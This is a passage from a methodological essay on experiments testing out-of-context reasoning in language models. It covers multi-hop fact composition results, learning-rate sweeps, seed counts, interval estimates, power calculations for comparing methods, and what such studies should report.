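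However, the training settings, rather than where the facts came from, might explain the difference between the two results. In the first experiment, Llama trained for one epoch (about 4,300 steps) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. In the second, it trained on only about 20 facts for 20 epochs (roughly 100 steps) at a learning rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. The number of steps times the learning rate was almost 600 times greater in the first experiment, which failed.

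Balesni and colleagues report in a footnote that, in preliminary experiments, the learning rate, number of epochs and use of paraphrases did not explain the difference, but they don't give the scores or the values they tried. Publishing results from each experiment run with the other's settings would make the negative result considerably stronger.

### The run on seed 42

A third experiment matched the first, except that the two invented facts appeared in the same document. Llama answered some combined questions correctly without writing out the steps, a result between the complete failure and the success with Scala.

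The researchers made this harder by inserting facts about other couples between the two facts. With three other couples, accuracy fell but remained above chance. With ten, accuracy was at chance, although the loss was still lower than for random answers.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader reported rerunning the version with three other couples and getting about 25% accuracy on seed 42, which they had used by accident. The paper reported about 5%. One of the researchers replied that variance was high in this version and that the published figure was an average over three seeds. An average of 5% could come from three runs near 5%, or from one run at 15% and two at zero.

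The exchange makes it less certain how strong the effect is in this condition and how much the extra couples weaken it. A higher score strengthens the conclusion that the model can sometimes answer such questions. The failure with separate documents is unaffected, because the reader's run did not test it.

The separate-document experiment would benefit from more seeds. If each run had a one-in-three chance of success, three seeds would all fail about 30% of the time. But a success rate that high is unlikely, because three other models also failed and the two intermediate attempts to help Llama made no difference.

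The 25% may not come from reasoning. Each document in this condition names four couples and four cities, so a model that recalled the document and picked one of its cities at random would be right a quarter of the time. The same reader raised this kind of objection, and the researcher agreed that the paper should have included such a baseline. The reader later said preliminary results suggested real two-step reasoning, and proposed counting how often the model gives one of the wrong cities from the right document. If it names the correct city much more often than each of the other three, it is doing more than picking at random.

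### A failure attributed to pretraining

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (June 2026) draw a much broader negative conclusion in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They argue that a model can combine facts about a person only if its pretraining data included that person in a context that combines facts.

The researchers pretrained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. Half of these people, the exposed half, also appeared in combined statements, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", in up to nine mixtures of formats. The unexposed half appeared only in ordinary biographies, and their friends and enemies were also unexposed. The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune each model on combined questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested it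 on the remaining exposed people and all the unexposed ones.

With the best mixture, the model correctly answered 76% of combined questions about the remaining exposed people and 1% of those about unexposed people. For unexposed people, accuracy was 1 to 2% with every mixture. The standard deviation over five seeds was below 0.6 percentage points. Poor recall doesn't explain the failure, because accuracy was zero even on questions for which the model recalled both facts.

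This failure is much more informative because the same model, after the same fine-tuning, could answer the same kind of question about exposed people. The fine-tuning was therefore not too weak in general, and the wording of the questions was not the obstacle.

But before concluding that exposure in pretraining is necessary, several alternatives would have to fail too:

- **Other learning rates.** The researchers tried nine combinations of LoRA ranks but only one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴. They applied LoRA to the embeddings and parts of the attention layers, not to the MLP blocks.
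- **Full fine-tuning that preserves the facts.** When they updated all the weights, accuracy on combined questions about exposed people reached 99%, but recall of single facts about unexposed people fell to 1%. A model that has forgotten the facts can't combine them, so this was not a test of whether it could. A lower rate or an earlier checkpoint might have preserved them.
- **Other pretraining runs.** The five seeds cover fine-tuning and evaluation. The very small spread between them therefore says nothing about variation in pretraining, which mattered more than fine-tuning in Yang and Park's experiments.
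- **An unexposed person with an exposed friend.** Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was new to Llama, but Scala was not. Karmim and colleagues kept the two halves separate, so they did not test the corresponding case.

They also used the same ratio of biographies to combined statements in most mixtures, and the largest model they tried had 774 million parameters. Scale could matter, since in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which used a two-step task with the facts in the prompt, only models with 8 billion parameters made real progress, reaching about 50% after training on a trillion tokens. That task doesn't measure OOCR, but the result shows that failure in a small model is weak evidence about a larger one.

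Models with a different design provide better evidence against the claim that exposure is necessary. When Zhang and Chen trained their looped model on answers alone, two of its three variants could combine facts through entities that appeared in no combined training example. Exposure was clearly not necessary for those two variants, although the models were tiny and the data were symbolic.

The claim may still be roughly correct for standard transformers, because there is a plausible reason for the failure. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on invented facts and found the same limit as Wang, Yue and colleagues. Even after long training, the model could not use a fact as the second step of an inference if that fact had appeared in training only on its own, because training had never required the model's upper layers to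 retrieve it.

The researchers tested this explanation by training only the upper layers on the missing single facts, presented as internal activations instead of words. This substantially raised accuracy on the combined questions, although the extra training included none of them. Using the same layers twice also raised accuracy, to 97% when only the second fact had been missing from combinations and 84% when both had. These results agree with Johnston and colleagues' conclusion that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to use it in two-step questions. If that is right, changing the LoRA learning rate is unlikely to improve accuracy on questions about the unexposed people, though nobody has checked.

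### Checks that strengthen a negative result

A high training-task score shows that the model learned what it was supposed to reason from. Without one, a failure at OOCR may just be a failure to learn. Training-task scores were high in the main experiments of the reversal-curse and two-hop studies, but not in the full fine-tuning run of Karmim and colleagues. However, a model can learn its facts perfectly at a learning rate that is bad for reasoning from them, as OLMo's results show.

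A positive control is a task on which the researcher expects success, run under the same settings as the task that fails. If the control fails too, something is wrong with the setup. In an inductive task, for example, researchers who want to show that a model can't infer an obscure city could also hide Paris in the same training run. If the model names Paris but not the obscure city, the settings can at least produce OOCR.

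A control that puts the facts in the prompt can show that the model understands the question, but it can't show that the fine-tuning settings were suitable, because it involves no fine-tuning. When Berglund and colleagues put the original fact in the prompt, GPT-3 reversed it at least 96% of the time. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined two or three facts from the prompt at least 94% of the time, but combined two facts from memory only 37 to 64% of the time, although they could recall every fact.

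The control task also has to be hard enough. An easy task may work over a wide range of learning rates, including some at which a harder task would fail. For instance, all-layer LoRA on Gemma worked on the simple risk task but failed on the hidden function and city tasks, and the success doesn't show that the learning rate suited the other two. The best control is a task that only just works, or one already known to work only over a narrow range of learning rates.

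The third check is a sweep of learning rates wide enough that the model fails to learn its training task at the lowest rates and training breaks down at the highest. A model that hasn't learned the facts can't reason from them, so any working range must lie between these extremes. The researcher then has to space the rates closely enough to hit that range, and repeat the sweep at more than one training length.

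Results also depend on the test prompt. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* found that performance on two-step questions rose smoothly when the prompt contained meaningless filler or repeated the problem. A model might therefore fail with an ordinary prompt and pass with a longer one, without any change to its weights.

### Whether a negative result can ever be finished

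One might object that no negative result could ever meet these standards. There will always be untested learning rates, ways of writing the data and models, and a critic can always say that one of them would have produced a positive result.

No finite set of experiments can show that OOCR is impossible under any settings, but researchers rarely need to make that claim. They can instead report, for example, that no run scored more than five points above baseline at any of eight learning rates, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, on three named models. Researchers can fully test this narrower claim, and it is useful to anyone who plans to train a similar model in a similar way. It also remains true if someone later succeeds with unusual data, as Ma and colleagues did with the reversal curse.

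A negative result from a good sweep is stronger evidence than one from a single setting, though either could have missed a setting that works. In the earlier calculation, the chance that the model was capable was 47% after a negative result at one setting and 17% after negative results across a good sweep. These numbers depend on guesses about how wide the working range might be, but anyone who dismisses the sweep has to argue that the range is narrow enough to fall between the tested settings or that it lies outside them. For the GPT-3 reversal experiments, that would be hard to argue for the learning rate and easier for the data.

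Theory can sometimes cover settings that no sweep could. Ma and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with one layer and fixed attention. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training it only on "A is B" leaves it scoring the correct name no higher than any other candidate when the question reverses the order. The proof covers every sufficiently small learning rate. Real language models have many layers and trainable attention, so the theorem doesn't establish how they will behave, but it gives a reason to expect failure at learning rates that researchers haven't tried.

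## How many settings and how many runs a claim needs

How much a failed sweep proves depends on how likely it was to find a working setting if one exists. Researchers can estimate this before they train anything. Suppose a fraction *p* of the settings they might choose would produce OOCR. If they draw *n* settings at random, every draw misses with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one working setting is

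1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This reaches 95% when *n* is at least log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*).

| Share of settings that work | Draws for an 80% chance | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 25% | 6 | 11 |
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |

According to *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015), the best of 59 random settings has at least a 95% chance of being in the top 5%. This is called the "rule of 59".

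The number of draws needed depends only on *p*, but *p* tends to shrink quickly when several settings matter. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of three settings that each have to lie in the right half of their range. Then *p* is 1/8 and 23 draws are needed. With six such settings, 191 would be needed.

*p* also depends on how researchers draw the learning rates. Suppose the search covers rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and only those from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ work. On a logarithmic scale, the working rates make up 17% of the space, so 16 draws are enough. On a linear scale, 90% of the draws would be above 10⁻⁴ and fewer than 1% would land in the working range, so the search would need more than 400 draws.

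When only one setting is varied, an evenly spaced grid is better than random draws. Eight learning rates evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ will always hit a working range that lies within those limits and spans a factor of three. Random draws would need 18 rates for a 95% chance of hitting the same range. If the working range spans only a factor of two, the grid has a 30% chance of missing it.

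Grids are less efficient when there are more settings to vary. A grid of eight learning rates, four training lengths and four batch sizes has 128 combinations but only eight learning rates, while 128 random draws would include 128 different rates. If the batch size turns out not to matter, the researchers who used the grid have trained each combination of learning rate and training length four times.

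These calculations assume that a working setting succeeds on every run. If only a share *q* of runs at a working setting succeed, and each setting drawn is run once, the calculations should use *pq* in place of *p*. For example, if a tenth of settings work and a third of runs at those settings succeed, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes 89 runs instead of 29.

### How many seeds to run at one setting

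If a third of runs at a setting succeed, three runs will all fail 30% of the time ((2/3)³ ≈ 0.30), and eight runs will all fail 4% of the time. Eight seeds are therefore a reasonable number to rule out a success rate of a third.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the success rate when all *n* runs fail. The 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the success rate at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time.

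| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |

Three failures are thus compatible with a setting at which most runs succeed. By the same reasoning, three successes out of three show only that the success rate is at least 37%. A researcher needs 29 successes in a row to claim that at least 90% of runs succeed.

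When some runs succeed and others fail, researchers need an interval designed for proportions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated test sets with as few as three questions. The usual intervals, which assume a bell curve, were unreliable for small samples, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The same mathematics applies to runs that pass or fail. For one success in three runs, the Wilson interval is 6% to 79%, and the more cautious exact interval is 1% to 91%.

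The software presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. Arawjo's observations are test items, but if the same cutoff were applied to runs, it would exclude many OOCR studies, which have fewer than 15 per setting. The cutoff seems too strict for success rates, since the exact interval is valid even for three runs, although it is very wide.

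Repeated evaluations of one model show the result of only one training run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the sampling seed. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points, and varied most on tests with only 30 or 40 questions. The paper recommends averaging at least ten evaluations, which is good advice for any OOCR study that samples answers.

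Checkpoints from the same run don't count as extra runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of that run. If a run has not reached a given level by the end of training, the paper treats the amount of training it received as a lower bound on the amount required. Similarly, if an OOCR run fails after 1,000 steps, it shows that success with that seed takes more than 1,000 steps, if it comes at all.

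### Why the usual intervals mislead when outcomes split

Researchers often report an interval for the average score instead of a success rate, usually the 95% *t*-interval. It extends *ts*/√*n* on either side of the mean, where *n* is the number of runs, *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *t* is a multiplier that is larger for small samples because *s* is then uncertain too. That distance is 2.5 standard deviations with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

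This works reasonably well when the scores form one cluster. Suppose instead that a third of runs score 90% and the rest score 5%, so the true average is 33%. In a third of experiments with three runs, the three scores agree, and are nearly always low. The standard deviation is then close to zero, and the interval is a narrow band around 5% or, occasionally, 90%. These experiments look the most precise, but their intervals miss the true average. As a result, a 95% interval contains the true average only 67% of the time.

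The bootstrap has the same problem. It repeatedly resamples the observed runs with replacement and measures how much the average changes. It can only reuse the observed scores, so if all three runs score 5%, every new sample also averages 5% and the interval has zero width.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied the bootstrap in a field where three to ten runs are normal. They trained each of five game-playing algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and checked what researchers would have concluded from smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs but good with ten. But the method they recommend pools the runs from all 26 games, and they warn that it is less useful for a single task with few runs, which is closer to the situation of an OOCR study with one hidden city.

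For scores that may form several clusters, Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs above every possible threshold τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs that score above τ) / (number of runs)

The curve shows the success rate across runs at every threshold. In the example with scores of 5% and 90%, it stays at one third between those scores, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. If all runs scored around 33%, the curve would fall steeply near that score, and a small change in the threshold could turn most successes into failures.

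### Comparing two models or methods

A comparison usually needs many more runs than a demonstration that OOCR can occur. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation *σ* and each group has *n* runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference Δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for *n* gives

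*n* = 15.7 (*σ*/Δ)²

runs in each group. With a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a difference of 10 points takes 16 runs per group and detecting one of 5 points takes 63. For a difference of 20 points the formula gives four, but it is a little optimistic for such small groups, and six would be safer.

The formula also works approximately for success rates, where the standard deviation is √(*q*(1 − *q*)) for a success rate *q*. To distinguish a method that succeeds in a third of runs from one that succeeds in two thirds, a study needs about 32 runs of each. With ten runs of each, it would usually fail to detect even this large a difference. Agarwal and colleagues stress that a nonsignificant difference may still be real.

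The weak point of the formula is *σ*, which researchers have to estimate from a few runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it at 4.4 points from three runs. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per group for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They couldn't run that many in either case. But even if scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 4.4 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. An 80% chance of detecting the larger effect could then require anything from 3 to about 300 seeds per group.

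Even six runs leave a lot of uncertainty. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) used six seeds to estimate how many runs a study would need to compare how unequally two speech models treat different accents. One comparison needed 94 runs per configuration, which the paper says to read as "more than anyone will train". It describes its figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. For comparing a single run of each method, it recommends ignoring any difference smaller than 2.77 standard deviations, or about 28 points if the standard deviation is 10 points.

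Researchers can reduce the number of runs by pairing them, which means training both methods on the same code names, comparison cities and data order. Any effect these have on both methods then cancels out in the comparison. If half of the variance between runs comes from sources the two methods share, pairing halves the number of runs needed. LoRA and full fine-tuning can share a dataset, but they can't share the starting values of LoRA's matrix A because full fine-tuning has no such matrix.

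Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose instead comparing two methods by how often a run of method A beats a run of method B. They suggest calling A better if it wins at least 75% of the time. Detecting a 75% win rate with a 5% chance of missing it takes 29 runs of each method. Detecting a 55% win rate takes more than 700.

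A method's best score also depends on how many settings the researchers tried. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting the expected best score for every number of trials. If *P*(*V* ≤ *v*) is the share of random trials that score *v* or less, the expected best of *n* trials is

Σ *v* [*P*(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − *P*(*V* < *v*)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the observed scores. Suppose method A scores 30% at every setting, while method B scores 60% at a quarter of settings and 5% at the rest. The expected best score for B is 19% with one trial, 29% with two and 37% with three. A therefore looks better to anyone who tries one or two settings, and B looks better to anyone who tries more.

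Dodge and colleagues found reversals like this in real comparisons. In classifying film reviews, a simple statistical model did better than a neural network with tuning budgets of up to ten trials, and worse with larger ones. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) notes that the tuning budget can also reverse a comparison between a smaller and a bigger model, so any claim that OOCR improves with scale could depend on the budget.

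A comparison between methods that had different numbers of trials can still be informative if the method with fewer trials wins, because more trials could only have raised its best score. If the method with more trials wins, as single-layer LoRA did on Gemma, the extra trials may be the reason.

### A budget of 64 runs

Suppose researchers have enough compute for 64 runs and want to know whether a model can infer the identity of City 50337. They consider learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ at one training length. Suppose the rates that work span a factor of three, and a third of runs at those rates succeed. The researchers could train eight seeds at each of eight rates, or screen the eight rates with a few seeds each, choose the best, and use the remaining runs for new seeds at that rate.

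The table shows the chance that no run in the first stage succeeds, assuming the working range contains only one of the eight learning rates. For comparison, it includes a case in which 90% of runs at that rate succeed. The last column shows roughly how precisely the new runs would measure a success rate of one third.

| Seeds per rate in the first stage | Runs left for the second stage | Chance of missing a rate where 1/3 succeed | Chance of missing a rate where 90% succeed | 95% interval from the new runs |
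|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 67% | 10% | ± 12 points |
| 3 | 40 | 30% | 0.1% | ± 14 points |
| 5 | 24 | 13% | 0.001% | ± 18 points |
| 8 | 0 | 4% | almost 0 | none |

The full eight-by-eight grid is least likely to miss the effect, but it estimates the success rate at the chosen setting from only eight runs, the same ones used to choose it. Screening with three seeds is about seven times as likely to miss the effect, but if it finds the effect, the 40 new runs give a much better estimate of how reliable the effect is. Three seeds are plenty for screening if most runs succeed at a learning rate that works.

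The researchers can get most of the benefit of both designs by deciding how to use the other 40 runs after seeing the first 24. If a rate looks promising, they use all 40 there. If no run has succeeded, they add five seeds at every rate, which completes the full grid and lowers the chance of missing the effect to 4%. But if a success first appears among those later runs, they have no runs left to confirm it.

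Neither design protects against a narrower working range. If the range spans only a factor of two, it includes none of the eight learning rates 30% of the time, and extra seeds don't help. Including the chance that all eight seeds fail, the full grid would miss the effect about 32% of the time. Using 16 rates with four seeds each would lower this to about 12%, and using 64 rates with one seed each would lower it to about 8%.

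So researchers who only want to find a success somewhere should try more learning rates before adding seeds at each one. This is true even for the wider range, which spans a factor of three. About ten of 64 different rates fall inside it, and there is only a 2% chance that all ten runs fail. But one run per rate gives a poor estimate of how often runs succeed at any particular rate, and a single success among 64 runs needs confirming.

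None of these designs would detect a success outside the searched range or at a training length the researchers didn't try. Testing a second length with the same precision takes another 64 runs. If the total is fixed at 64 runs, researchers could use four seeds at each combination of eight learning rates and two lengths. If an effect appears at only one combination, and in a third of runs there, this design would miss it 20% of the time.

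### Choosing a setting and then testing it

Testing more learning rates raises the chance of a false positive. If OOCR doesn't occur at any of eight learning rates, and researchers run an independent test at each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. They could require a *p*-value below 0.05/8 at each learning rate, which brings the overall risk back to about 5% but makes real effects harder to detect. Or they could use the sweep only to choose a learning rate, then run one test on new models.

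Counting successful runs has the same problem. Suppose a run that has learned nothing passes the threshold 1% of the time, perhaps because it happens to favour Paris. Among 64 such runs, there is a 47% chance that at least one will pass. Two passes at the same learning rate are much better evidence, because the eight-by-eight grid would produce them by chance only about 2% of the time. If a third of runs at one learning rate succeed, there is an 80% chance that at least two of the eight runs at that rate will pass.

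Testing the chosen model on new questions about Paris can show whether it did well on the first set by chance. Only new runs with different seeds can rule out a lucky seed, and they should also hide other cities, in case the chosen learning rate works well only for Paris.

Reusing the chosen setting for all the new runs saves a lot of compute, but Bouthillier and colleagues argue that researchers should ideally repeat the whole search for every final measurement. With a search of *T* trials and *k* measurements, that takes about *k* × *T* runs, while searching once and then changing the seeds takes about *k* + *T*. On their tasks, 100 measurements took 1,070 hours with repeated searches and 21 hours with a single search.

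The cheaper method is biased because one search may have found an unusually good or bad setting, and every later run inherits it. The runs are then correlated. If their variance is *V* and their average correlation is *ρ*, the variance of their mean is

*V*/*k* + *ρV*(*k* − 1)/*k*

Adding runs shrinks the first term but not the second. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the initial weights between runs, even 100 runs were equivalent to no more than about two runs of the ideal method. When they also changed the data split, data order and other random choices, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. This is a reason to draw new code names and training documents for each OOCR run, as Treutlein and colleagues did.

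The conclusion can also depend on which settings the researchers searched. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known experiment in which Adam trained an image classifier less well than simpler optimisers. The original search had varied the learning rate but left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When Cooper and colleagues also varied one of these, a constant called ε, Adam did as well as the others. Both results came with confidence intervals, but these measured only the variation within each search, not the effect of searching different settings.

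Their remedy is to split a large random search into several smaller ones and accept a conclusion only if all of the smaller ones support it. They tested a looser version by running each optimiser 200 times, repeatedly drawing small samples from the results, and recording which conclusion most of each sample supported. About 79% of the samples contradicted the claim that the simplest optimiser beats Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would reject the claim, and one who requires 80% would draw no conclusion. The method still relies on a sensible search space, so they first ran a coarse search and shifted its limits until Adam's performance began to fall.

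Comparing only the best runs of two methods can give the opposite result from comparing all their runs. In lecture slides, Riezler and Hagmann re-examined a fine-tuning method for text summarisation, whose published results were the best of ten seeds. When they compared each method's best run, they also found a small, significant improvement over an older method. But when they included all 30 runs of the new method, over six settings, and all 18 of the old one, the old method was significantly better. One setting of the new method explained 15% of the variance in one of the quality scores, while the seed explained less than 1%.

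Counting all 30 runs is a harsh test, because anyone using the method would avoid its worst settings. The best run shows what the method can achieve after a search, and the average shows what to expect from picking one of the tested settings at random. Both are useful, but if a paper reports only the best run, readers can't tell how hard the search was.

### Whether anyone can afford this

For small open models, a 64-run sweep takes little compute. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) completed about 1,094 rounds of data generation, LoRA fine-tuning and evaluation in about 518 GPU-hours on gaming graphics cards. That is about 28 minutes per round, so 64 rounds would take about 30 hours on one card. The paper used five seeds per condition, which changed the adapter's starting values and the data order, but all five runs shared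 one dataset. Generating new data for each run would be an improvement.

With larger models, a run can take two days, as in *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization*, and 64 runs one after another would then take about four months. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which pretrained models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, used three seeds for nearly all its main comparisons but only one for most learning-rate sweeps. It notes that repeating runs with independent seeds is uncommon at this scale. Its results also show the risk of screening with one seed. At one setting, the run with seed 42, the seed used for most of the sweeps, diverged, while the runs with the other two seeds converged.

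Experiments are harder to control and repeat when a model is available only through a company's fine-tuning service. The base learning rate is hidden, the customer may not be able to set the seed, and the company may withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the experiment. Bouthillier and colleagues say that their framework doesn't apply to models that researchers buy access to and can't train. A fine-tuning service falls between those models and ones that researchers train themselves, because researchers can still vary the data, the number of epochs and the learning-rate multiplier, and repeat runs with new code names.

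It is therefore unreasonable to expect a full sweep from every study of a large model. But a setting that takes too much compute to test might still work, so a study without a full sweep has to make a weaker claim. If a model infers several hidden cities in one run, that is enough to show that OOCR can occur, even without a sweep. If five runs at one setting all fail, the researchers can conclude that this setting probably works less than 45% of the time, but not that the model lacks the ability.

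*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) is a good example of matching claims to the number of runs. Limited resources allowed only one run per condition, so the paper describes the differences between conditions without drawing statistical conclusions, and says that a firm answer would need at least five seeds. It also cautions against treating the many steps of one run as independent observations, which would make a single run look like a large sample.

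A smaller open model can help researchers decide which learning rates to try on an expensive one. If the small model works best at 10⁻⁵, they might test five rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ on the larger model, with two seeds each. This is a sensible use of ten runs, but if only one of those rates works, and only a third of runs at that rate succeed, both seeds there will fail 44% of the time. The small model's results can't support a negative claim about the large one either, since even models of similar size can have different best rates. With a fine-tuning service, the researchers would have to guess where to centre the range of learning-rate multipliers.

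Researchers can also study fewer tasks. Treutlein and colleagues trained 102 models across five tasks. The same number of runs would have covered a 64-run sweep on one task, with 38 left to confirm the result. Five tasks were probably the better choice for a first demonstration, but one task with a proper sweep would be more useful in a later study meant to show that OOCR is reliable, or that a model can't do it.

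### What to report

Reporting takes almost no work once the runs exist, but researchers often leave out details readers need. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. They found that 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% reported how many settings were tried and 8% reported the limits of the search. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

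Readers need different information for different claims about out-of-context reasoning (OOCR), but all four kinds of claim need a baseline and a threshold for success that the researchers set before seeing the results.

| | OOCR can occur | It occurs reliably | It is stronger in A than in B | It does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings searched and failed | Everything tried before the success, including prompts and layers | Limits of the stated range and each setting tested inside it | Search limits and number of trials for A and B separately | Every setting, with the limits and spacing of the sweep |
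| Result of every run | All scores, since one success in 64 runs means less than one in three | All scores, including runs that diverged | All scores, showing which runs are paired | All scores, including the highest |
| Success rate with its interval | Successes among new runs at the chosen setting, if affordable | Lower bound at each setting, such as 90% after 29 successes in 29 runs | Both rates and the interval for their difference | Upper bound at each setting, such as 31% after no successes in eight runs |
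| Training-task score | Helpful for explaining the failed runs | For every run, to show whether it warns of failure | At each method's best setting and with the two methods matched | For every run, to show that the model learned the facts |
| Compute | Number of runs and total cost before the first success | Cost per run and number of seeds | Budget for each method, with the expected best score at smaller budgets | Total runs and the longest training length |
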